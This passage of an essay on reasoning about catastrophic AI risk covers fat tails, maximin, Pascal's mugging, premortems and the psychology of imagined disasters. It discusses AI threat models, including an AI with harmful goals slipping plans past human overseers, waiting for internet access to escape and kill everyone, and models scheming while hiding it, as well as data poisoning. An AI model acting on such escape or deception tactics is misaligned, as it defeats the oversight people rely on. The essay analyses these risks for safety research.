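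But someone who puts the risk at 10% is far above the break-even point. Their estimate could be fifty times too high and slowing down would still be worthwhile. If slowing down removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 1 in 80, and an estimate of 10% could be no more than eight times too high. People can therefore disagree widely about the risk from AI and still agree on a precaution that requires little sacrifice. Sunstein (2024) recommends this kind of break-even calculation in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, for regulators who know the range of possible benefits but not their probabilities.

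### Fat tails

Weitzman also argues that expected-loss sums can become unreliable when extreme outcomes are possible. In a *thin-tailed* distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of an extreme value falls very quickly as the value gets more extreme. In a *fat-tailed* distribution it falls much more slowly. Weitzman compares two curves for how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C, and they still agree at 4.5°C:

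| Warming of at least | Thin-tailed curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
| 6°C | 1 in 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 71 |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 125 |

Past data give a fair picture of the middle of a distribution but contain few extreme cases, so an analyst cannot be sure which curve is right. If the analyst thinks the two curves are equally likely to be right, the chance of at least 10°C is the average of their figures, or about 1 in 140. This is half the fat-tailed figure but 10,000 times the thin-tailed one. Doubt about a reassuring model therefore raises the estimated chance of disaster far above the model's own estimate.

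Weitzman describes a race between how fast probability falls and how fast damage rises as disasters get larger. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and smaller chances of disasters that kill ten million, a hundred million and a billion. If each is a hundred times less likely than the one before, the expected deaths shrink from 100,000 to 10,000 to 1,000 to 100, and an analyst could safely ignore the largest disasters. If each is only half as likely as the one before, the expected deaths grow from 100,000 to 500,000 to 2.5 million to 12.5 million, so the total depends mostly on the largest disaster the analyst includes.

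If the disasters could grow without limit, the total would be infinite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem. In its most extreme form, the theorem implies that society should be willing to give up everything it produces to avoid a fat-tailed disaster.

Nordhaus replied that people do not behave like this. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he calculated that the theorem would justify spending $10 trillion to avoid a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, while the world was spending perhaps $4 million a year tracking dangerous asteroids. Nordhaus also noted that the infinite result requires unlimited losses as well as a fat tail. Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but pointed out that limiting the loss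 only replaces infinity with a very large number, which can depend heavily on the limit chosen.

If one counts only people who are alive now, the loss from extinction is finite, so the dismal theorem doesn't make the expected loss from AI infinite. Weitzman's warning about models still applies. An analyst might fit a bell curve to the harm done by ordinary software failures and calculate that AI has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone, but that low figure would depend mostly on the choice of curve. Weitzman himself listed "runaway rogue computers" among the other possible global catastrophes, although he found climate change especially worrying.

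### When maximin makes sense

Maximin is attractive when nobody can trust the probabilities, because it doesn't use any. Sunstein explains this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or are shot, and with option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B, which seems wise if you have no idea of the odds. If you knew that the chance of being shot was only 1 in 10 million, you might reasonably prefer A.

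Gardiner based his defence of maximin on the work of John Rawls, who thought that it made most sense when three things were true:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster they can dream up.

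Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he accepts it for some catastrophes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend preventing a worst case that is fairly likely, or one so bad that its expected loss is high even if it is unlikely. Maximin adds more when the risk has a fat tail or when nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare, since people can often at least give a range, such as 1% to 5%. For extinction, that range would mean an expected loss of 80 to 400 million lives.

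Even without probabilities, Sunstein wants people to compare the sizes of the gains and losses. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, while another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Maximin favours the first option. This makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if both are minor losses and 15 is much better than 10. Sunstein supports maximin most strongly when one worst case is much worse than the other, the possible gains are similar and the safe choice doesn't cost too much. He also warns that a society facing twenty possible catastrophes could spend all its money on preventing one of them and have none left for a lesser disaster that had a 90% chance of happening.

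A catastrophe from AI clearly fits Rawls's description of an outcome that people could hardly accept, and there is little agreement on its probability. But few people would say they care little about AI's potential benefits. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban. A defender of maximin can answer that a delay only postpones the gains, although some patients would die waiting for a cure. Maximin better supports precautions that would keep most of the gains, such as thorough safety tests before a company releases a new system. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn more.

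### When caution has a worst case too

Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong rule against taking risks forbids every choice, because doing nothing is risky too. Advanced AI might kill everyone, but without it people might fail to stop an engineered plague that would do the same. A country that stopped building AI might also leave the technology to a more reckless rival. Maximin could settle Schneier's choice between a nuclear meltdown and anarchy, because one is worse than the other, but it provides no way to choose between extinction by AI and extinction by plague.

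The natural reply is to compare how likely each worst case is and how much the decision would change that likelihood. Suppose that building advanced AI soon would create a 5% risk of extinction but cut the risk from a plague from 2% to 1%. The total risk would be about 6% with AI and 2% without it, so waiting would be safer. But this comparison requires probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid. If the risk from AI were 0.5%, the total with AI would be about 1.5%, and building it would be safer.

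Comparing both worst cases also takes more imagination, because it means working out the dangers of caution as carefully as those of AI. Weitzman applies the same standard to climate change when he says people should consider whether carbon dioxide buried underground might escape. Sunstein wants regulators to consider the best cases as well, since a new technology may have a small chance of producing a "miracle".

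Governments may not make this comparison fairly. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when they would have to pay now for benefits that come much later. This would justify pushing them only towards precautions that pass the comparison.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics also object that a large enough imagined loss can outweigh any evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this problem in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet. The mugger says he has magic powers and will reward Pascal the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion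 happy days. Multiplying the reward by its probability gives 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

More evidence against the mugger would not help Pascal. If it made the promise a million times less likely, the mugger could make the reward a million times larger. People can similarly argue that the future might contain a septillion people, so even a 1 in a sextillion chance of preventing extinction would be worth a thousand lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the argument without magic. Its mugger asks for a drink in a pub and relies on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act will change the future of humanity.

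Pascal could refuse by limiting how much any outcome can count, though in Bostrom's story he accepts no such limit. If he counted only the eight billion people alive today, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of them all being killed would mean an expected loss of less than a millionth of a life, and he could keep his wallet. But this limit gives no weight to future generations, which are the main reason some people care about existential risk. A higher limit would include some of them, but then whether he should refuse would depend on how high the limit was.

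He could also ignore any probability below some threshold, much as Gardiner ignores unrealistic threats. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that people should not dismiss risks of one in a million or more as Pascal's muggings. Pilots train for engine failure, though a jet engine fails about once in every 400,000 hours of flight. Thresholds can also mislead, because people can divide a large risk into small ones. Crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury, by the post's estimate. Someone who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would never look, and crossing once a day for fifty years would give them about a 14% chance of being hurt.

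A threshold is also hard to apply when the estimates are poor. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which people who gave odds of a million to one or more that they were correct were right only 90% of the time. An expert who says that AI has less than a one in a million chance of killing everyone could be wrong by a similar margin. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who replied to the post, would look instead at the evidence behind the number. He would act on a one in a trillion chance of preventing an asteroid strike if the estimate came from good astronomical data, but not if somebody had more or less made it up. By this standard, tiny estimates of the risk from AI would deserve little weight, because nobody has data like that for AI.

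Another response is to compare opposite possibilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that a god might punish people for believing in him, just as another might reward them. Similarly, a second mugger might punish Pascal for paying the first. These possibilities would cancel out only if they were almost exactly equally likely. With a septillion lives at stake, a difference of 1 in a sextillion between the two probabilities would amount to a thousand lives in expectation.

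The economist Robin Hanson suggested treating a claim as less credible the more people it implies one person could affect. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky, who coined the term, objected that this might lead people to dismiss dangers that are likely enough to act on.

### If the risk is 10%

Most people who worry about AI do not rely on tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that when people working in AI safety are asked about the chance of human extinction in the next decade, they give figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. The post's own estimate is perhaps 1%, which it notes is about how common red hair is. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at 10–25%.

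If the risk of extinction is 10%, the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on a special rule for tiny probabilities, on counting future generations, or on maximin. The expected loss is 800 million lives, which people can weigh against the cost of precautions as they would for any other danger.

The 10% figure is uncertain and disputed. Hinton himself called any such probability "a wild guess", and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, considers catastrophe from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But even if the figure is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is still eight million lives. It would have to be 100,000 times too high for the risk to fall to one in a million.

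A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety raised a different problem, which is that one person may have almost no influence on the risk even if it is large. If a researcher's whole career reduced the probability of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but if the reduction were one in a trillion, it would save less than a hundredth of a life. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* compares AI safety work to voting, which can be worthwhile because a single vote has a tiny chance of changing something that affects millions of people. But voters can estimate that chance from the size of the electorate and how close the election is. AI safety researchers have no such way to estimate their influence, and some of their work may increase the risk by helping companies build more powerful systems.

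## The case for using worst cases as a tool and not as a forecast

An engineer may load a model bridge until it collapses to find its weak points, without expecting real traffic to be that heavy. Some people who study AI use imagined catastrophes in the same way. They think through a disaster to find flaws in a plan or to choose what to work on, and leave the question of how likely it is for later or to other people. This avoids most of Schneier's criticisms, since nobody acts as if the worst were certain. But it works only if people can imagine a disaster in detail without coming to expect it.

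### Six reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in 2021, just after noticing that he had been confusing two reasons for assuming the worst. He gives six such reasons that researchers might have.

Sometimes an opponent is looking for the weak point. A burglar will try every window, so locking nine out of ten makes a house less than 90% safe. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the plans of an AI with harmful goals, and thinks the AI would probably get something harmful past them. Even if only one in a million possible plans were disastrous, an AI searching for such a plan could find it, while one choosing at random would almost never pick it.

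Bad outcomes can also be common without anybody aiming for them. A key found in the street will almost certainly not open your front door, although nobody chose it to keep you out. Some researchers believe that training an AI is similar, because most of the systems it could produce are unsafe even though the company wants a safe one. On their view, if half of those systems were safe, humanity would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

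Shlegeris had confused these two situations. Suppose one in every thousand systems that training could produce is dangerous and able to pass all the company's tests. If training doesn't select for such systems, the chance of getting one is 0.1%, and a new test that caught half of them would halve the risk. Now suppose the company already has a dangerous AI that can pass the tests in a thousand ways. Blocking 999 of them achieves almost nothing, because the AI will use the one that is left. Someone who confuses the two situations may reject a useful test in the first because it isn't perfect, or trust an imperfect test in the second.

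Another reason to expect trouble, which Shlegeris credits to fellow AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that people are usually too optimistic about their plans. The psychologist Roger Buehler and two colleagues asked students how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students predicted about 49 days on average but took about 56.

In all these cases, a person who assumes the worst is making a prediction that could be wrong. Shlegeris's other three reasons apply even to people who expect things to go well.

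Cryptographers design codes on the assumption that a spy reads every message. This assumption can be unrealistic and still useful, because a code that survives constant spying also works when nobody is listening. If cryptographers can't find such a code, they learn that people need another way to stop spies from intercepting messages. Similarly, some AI researchers look for safety methods that companies would adopt without an international agreement, though they think one is possible. But a bad enough assumption can make a problem impossible to solve. Some machine-learning researchers think most worst-case assumptions do this in their field, and that milder ones would lead to methods that work.

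Another reason is to put effort where it makes the most difference. A tutor with one spare hour should probably spend it with the pupil who has an even chance of passing, since the best pupil will pass anyway and the worst will fail anyway. Shlegeris supposes that the risk from AI follows an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, as safety research advances:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(progress − difficulty))

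The same small step of progress (0.1 on this scale) then has very different effects:

| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 |

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that AI safety is easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 50% risk. The researcher's forecast is a risk of about 6%. Yet work that helps only if the problem is hard would reduce the overall risk by 0.25 percentage points, about three times as much as work that helps only if it is easy. So the researcher could sensibly spend every day on the hard case, despite thinking it only 10% likely. This calculation ignores how many other people are already working on each case. The same reasoning implies that someone like Soares, who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, should instead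 work on cases that are better than he expects.

The last reason is called "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. Pilots run through a long checklist before take-off even though each item is almost always fine. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who gets a job labelling a company's AI training data and poisons it. He doesn't think this is likely, but he can believe there are a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. Together they could add up to a serious risk, like Yudkowsky's seven separate dangers.

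So when somebody calls a scenario far-fetched, the right reply depends on why the researcher raised it. Researchers who don't know how they would reply don't know whether they are making a forecast. The cryptographer and the pilot can agree that the scenario is far-fetched, because they aren't making a forecast. A researcher who fears an opponent has to argue that the opponent exists and could find the weak spot, and one who thinks that most outcomes are bad has to show that bad outcomes outnumber good ones.

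### The security mindset

Security engineers use the term "security mindset" for the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would. Schneier did much to popularise the phrase in a 2008 essay that began with a toy ant farm. The box contained a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to post the ants to. A friend was surprised that you could get ants in the post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone you named.

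Yudkowsky has long argued that people working on AI need this mindset. Shlegeris agrees for cases where an AI may be working against its makers, and says the makers should then look for systems that they "can strongly argue are infallible". But he worries less than Yudkowsky about an AI that becomes so clever during training that it escapes by some unknown trick of physics. He thinks the AI is more likely to wait for the company to connect it to the internet, which the company would want to do anyway to make money, and then kill everyone.

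The security mindset helps people see how an attack could succeed, but not whether anybody will try it. Schneier could see how to send ants to a stranger without expecting many people to do it, and he taught people to think like attackers while also criticising worst-case thinking. Security engineers can safely assume that burglars and hackers exist, but whether an AI system has harmful goals is a separate question. Someone who spends all day assuming that it does could easily forget to check.

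### Different people for the story and the odds

Shlegeris leaves it to researchers to remember which reason they are using. Carpenter and colleagues would give the imagining and the estimating to different people. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on records sees only the catastrophes that have happened. "Dark speculation" is their name for writing detailed stories about new ones, over and over, so that somebody can estimate them. It would work like this:

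1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of people with experience of estimating risks, on the model of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters also watch real incidents and update their estimates for those.
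4. The agency combines the figures into a new estimate of the total risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on the next story.

Part of this already happens in the United States, where a Treasury programme shares the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers. In a 2024 exercise, the Treasury asked insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023. The car holds 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres north-east. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and workers' medical bills. The details make these estimates possible because an insurer can look up which of its customers are downwind.

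But the Treasury asks mainly about losses. The chance of the attack is harder to estimate, and the scenario's details add to the difficulty. The probability that somebody will blow up a car at that corner at that minute is practically zero. For a useful estimate, the underwriters would have to decide what counts as a similar attack and estimate the chance of any such attack on an American city. Tobes had the same trouble when choosing which past events to compare with AI.

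Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar story about AI. A terrorist asks an AI system for poisons that are cheap to make from common ingredients, and gets into a laboratory to make five vials of nerve agent. On a February morning, when nobody notices gloves and a mask, the terrorist leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system shuts down. A story like this is useful even without a probability, because it shows where somebody could have stopped the attack. An AI company could have flagged the questions, for example, and security agencies could have checked laboratories for the ingredients.

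Their loss model multiplies how often each kind of catastrophe happens by the average loss when it does, and adds up the results. If λ is the number of events a year and ξ is the average loss, the expected yearly loss is λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ and so on. (The full version also has a term for small everyday losses, which dark speculation leaves alone.) Here it is with invented figures:

| Kind of event | How often | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
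|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents already on record | Twice a year | $50 million | $100 million |
| An attack so far only imagined | Once in 200 years | $100 billion | $500 million |

The total is $600 million a year. An analyst who relied on the records alone would report $100 million, and there is a 90% chance that no attack in the next twenty years would expose the mistake. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who thinks of some of the imagined disasters without a formal exercise. If this analyst counted a fifth of the imagined risk, the estimate would be $200 million, still only a third of the total. Neither estimate includes disasters that nobody has imagined.

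This result assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If they consistently guessed too high, the analyst who ignored imagined disasters might be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues take this problem seriously and call it "hyperanxiety". Suppose fear leads the writer of the story to expect the attack once every ten years. The expected loss would then be $10 billion a year, which might persuade a regulator to delay AI. Underwriters who stuck to once in 200 years would bring the estimate back down to $500 million a year. The writers therefore guard against complacency by adding disasters that no record contains, while the underwriters treat each story sceptically to keep exaggerated fear in check.

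The arrangement fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues admit that it could then produce a false alarm that someone who had never read the stories would avoid. The underwriters have no pride invested in the story because they didn't write it, but they still have to read it, and they may find it as vivid as the writer does. Asking them to estimate the chance of such an attack both before and after they read the story would be safer. They would also lack the yearly claims that ordinary underwriters can check their estimates against.

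Another problem is that writers may prefer dramatic disasters. Terrorists could also read the published stories, and an AI with harmful goals might choose something nobody had written about, so Carpenter and colleagues would keep some stories secret. They also warn that people who have written many stories may think they have covered everything. They offer a mathematical model but no field test, and they say the best way to find out whether the idea is useless is to try it.

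### Premortems

Companies use a simpler version of this exercise, called a premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. In the version the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) describes in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including ones that would normally seem impolite, and then they take turns reading them out. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

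In one premortem on software for planning air campaigns, a man who had said nothing in a long earlier meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers had already written a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Schneier objects to people who treat the worst as certain. Participants in a premortem do this, but only for the length of a meeting.

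Klein cites one study, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He says that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that this is wrong. People who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who imagined that it might. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could have been bad guesses.

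In 2010 Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem by giving 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak and having them assess it in one of five ways. The students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. Their confidence also rose the most when they went on to think of solutions. However, the experiment couldn't show whether the students were right to lose confidence, because nobody knew whether the plan would have worked.

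An experiment that Collins dates to 2016 comes closer to measuring accuracy, because it used a real project whose problems were already known. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers, had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of experts scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting risks that people on the original project had missed. There were only about twenty teams, but this is the best evidence that assuming failure helps people identify real dangers and not just list more possible ones.

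The biggest set of experiments is less encouraging. In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer report three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. The participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and gave reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Imagining failure reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they did no more than the others to improve their results. People who spend a premortem on bad luck will not find much to fix, though this may matter less for a project team than for a football fan, since the team can redesign its plan.

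### Looking back from a failed 2030

In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works for OpenAI, published something like a premortem for AI. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* asks readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for everyone, and to explain why. Barak says the year could just as well be 2040. He calls himself an optimist and thinks things will more likely than not go well.

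Barak describes several families of disaster. People might use AI for a devastating cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. AI systems might escape human control. A few people might use AI to take over a democracy, or authoritarian countries might use it to overpower democratic ones. Barak guesses that if AI does turn out badly, there will be no single cause. He calls this family the "hot mess". In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and data centre construction slows. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, and the American government panics and keeps new models for itself. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a brief advantage and strikes first. He compares this to the First World War, which nobody intended to last four years.

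Imagining several worst cases helps Barak compare remedies. Restricting powerful AI to the government and a few trusted companies would make it harder for terrorists to get, but would also make it easier for a small group to seize power. Giving everyone access would do the reverse. A planner who had imagined only the terrorist attack would see no reason to hesitate over the restrictions. Barak looks for measures that help in most of the scenarios, such as better safety research, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and giving courts, legislatures and journalists strong AI of their own.

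He also argues that today's models are mostly not yet the opponent that the security mindset assumes. They cheat and disobey, but their failures are related to the task they were given, and by and large they don't pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He admits that more capable models could start scheming in this way, and that some people think models already do but hide it too well for anyone to notice. Finding no schemers is reassuring only to the extent that the search was likely to find them, as was true of the weapons inspections in Iraq.

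Barak gives no probabilities for his scenarios and no estimates of the losses, so he has done only the writer's part of dark speculation, not the underwriters'. He relies on his own judgement about which disasters are more realistic. He also concludes that companies should keep releasing their best models to the public, and OpenAI sells such models. He may well be right, but that commercial interest is another reason to have somebody else estimate the odds.

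### Can one person do both?

Cryptographers design systems on the assumption that a spy is reading every message, and few of them seem to believe that one really is. But they can state this assumption in one sentence, without picturing the spy, giving him a motive or feeling afraid of him. Someone who writes a scenario about AI has to make it believable, and may persuade themselves in the process. In experiments, people who explain how an imagined event came about tend to think it more likely afterwards, though thinking through alternatives weakens the effect.

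Barak seems to have used worst cases as a tool without treating them as forecasts. He wrote *You will be OK*, an essay advising readers to think positive, and a few months later he was working out how the world could end up in a nuclear war. He says he loses some sleep over his scenarios, but he remains an optimist. He also imagined several different disasters and described a golden age in the opening paragraph, which may have protected him from believing too much in any one disaster. Still, he is only one person, and he may be an optimist by temperament.

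People who imagine in a premortem that a plan has failed become less confident in it, so the assumption does affect their estimate. This helps most project teams, because they start out too confident. The benefit is less clear for a researcher who already puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%. The students with the flu plan recovered some of their confidence once they had thought of solutions. A project team can often reach that stage within an hour, but AI safety researchers may spend years on a failure that nobody knows how to fix.

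Working in a group doesn't seem to change how much confidence people lose when they imagine failure. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students judge a university's plan for dealing with a security breach, and found that imagining the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did the premortem alone or in groups, with no significant difference in how much confidence they lost. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Everyone in the groups had also imagined the failure, so it didn't test dark speculation, in which the people who give the odds are not the people who wrote the story.

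A researcher who works alone can borrow part of that arrangement by writing down a probability before starting on a scenario and another after finishing it. If the second is higher, the researcher can ask what changed. The estimate ought to rise if the work turned up a fact, such as that nobody checks who orders a dangerous ingredient, but it should stay where it was if the work added only details such as the gloves and the February morning.

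It is safer to have one person write the scenario and another estimate its odds, because the second person hasn't spent a month making the disaster convincing. But people who choose to write about AI catastrophes were probably already worried about them, and an organisation that hired its estimators from the same circle of friends might get the same opinion twice. Good estimates also don't help if planners ignore them, as may have happened with RAND's scenarios about a surprise attack.

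Dark speculation is also meant to protect the estimate that the agency publishes, and does nothing for the judgement of the people who write the stories. Even if the underwriters decide that a nerve agent attack on the subway is extremely unlikely, a writer who has spent the week imagining one may still overestimate the risk when deciding how to get home.

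## Does imagining a disaster make it seem more likely?

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and then to predict the real result. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) reported that students who had imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who had imagined Ford winning, although nobody had learned anything new about either man. Most experiments since then have found a similar effect, but the exceptions matter for people whose job is to imagine disasters.

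### The early experiments

Carroll also asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team, the previous champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ. This may be because a major game is easier to picture than a win-loss record.

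Carroll asked some of the students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Psychologists had thought that people come to believe in an event because they work out what could cause it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide. Although they knew the suicide was hypothetical, they thought it more likely afterwards. But Carroll's students who explained the outcome made the same predictions as those who only imagined it. Carroll concluded that the availability heuristic was enough to account for the effect. Once people have pictured an event, they can picture it again more easily, and they take that ease as a sign that the event is likely.

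In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine events in their own lives. People who pictured themselves winning a contest or being arrested then thought it more likely to happen to them than people who had not pictured it, Rivadulla-Duró (2025) reports in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*. In another of their experiments, some homeowners heard about the features of cable television and others imagined using it. Weeks later, 19.5% of the first group and 47.4% of the second signed up. The cable result is weak evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because picturing a pleasant evening in front of the television may simply have made people want cable more.

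The availability heuristic also implies that an event should seem less likely if people try to picture it and can't. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) tested this in an experiment first published in 1985, *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. Students read about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused headaches, muscle aches and low energy, which are easy to imagine. Others read that it caused an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation, which are harder to imagine. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and those who tried to imagine the harder ones thought they were less likely to.

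So imagination could make the risk from AI seem either higher or lower than it is. Tobes could easily picture drones over East London. Someone else might try to picture software taking control of the world, find that nothing comes to mind, and decide that it won't happen. This result fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that people underrate the risk of extinction because they have never seen one.

How somebody describes a risk can also make examples easier to imagine. In experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered a defendant who said that a DNA match with the murderer was a coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

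### Imagining the same event repeatedly

Researchers who write about catastrophes may imagine the same scene repeatedly for weeks. In 1983 Craig Anderson found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as giving blood, the more likely they thought they were to do it. But giving blood is a choice, so the participants may have been forming a plan as well as making a prediction.

*Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) used events that people had less control over. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the experimenters combined these at random into prompts, such as a particular friend, a baseball stadium and a phone. For each prompt, the students had 12.5 seconds to imagine a scene with all three that could happen in the next five years and would make them feel good, bad or neutral. The next day they imagined half of the scenes once and the other half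 four times, and rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5.

De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, did much the same with events that had already happened. Students remembered real events and imagined them going differently. Someone whose friends had sung "Happy Birthday", for example, might imagine that they had forgotten the date. The average plausibility ratings in the two studies were:

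| What students imagined | Once | Four times |
|---|---|---|
| A bad future event | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| A good future event | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| A neutral future event | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| A past event going worse | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| A past event going better | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| A neutral change to a past event | 3.93 | 3.86 |

Repeatedly imagining good and bad future events made them seem more plausible, but repeatedly imagining changes to the past made those changes seem less plausible. De Brigard and his colleagues suggest that this is because people can compare an imagined past with what really happened, and each time they go over it they notice more things that would have had to be different. People can't make that comparison for an imagined future, including an AI takeover.

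Ease of imagining can't fully explain these results. After four rounds, the students found the altered past easier to picture but less plausible. Neutral future events also became much easier to picture (from 3.04 to 3.77 out of 5) but not significantly more plausible. Emotion may matter more, since the students whose plausibility ratings rose the most also tended to find the scenes more arousing after repetition. That correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for ease, though with only 30 students the difference could be due to chance.

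The students at first thought the bad events less plausible than neutral ones, but imagining a bad event four times closed the gap. That change may have been a mistake, because they had good reason to find the bad events less plausible. When Szpunar and Schacter asked 15 of the students about their next five years, the students expected 18% of their daily experiences to be negative and 44% to be neutral.

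The students were also rating plausibility, not probability. You can find it entirely plausible that your house will burn down and still think the chance is tiny. We can't tell from a rise of half a point on a five-point scale whether an AI researcher who began with an estimate of 5% would end up at 6% or 20%.

### Results that do not fit

Hirsch, Perman and colleagues (2015), in *Delineating the Role of Negative Verbal Thinking in Promoting Worry*, found no effect on probability. They recruited 80 people in London who worried a great deal. All of them named their main worry and the worst that could come of it. Half then spent six minutes thinking about bad outcomes, and the other half thought about good ones. Afterwards everyone rated the bad outcome they had named. Converted to marks out of 10, the averages were:

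| | After thinking about bad outcomes | After thinking about good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it was | 6.35 | 6.05 |
| How bad it would be | 8.26 | 7.00 |

Chance could easily explain the difference in perceived likelihood, but not the difference in perceived badness. Like the traveller who imagines a medical bill ten times too large but gets the odds right, the people who had thought about bad outcomes could overreact to a danger without overestimating its probability.

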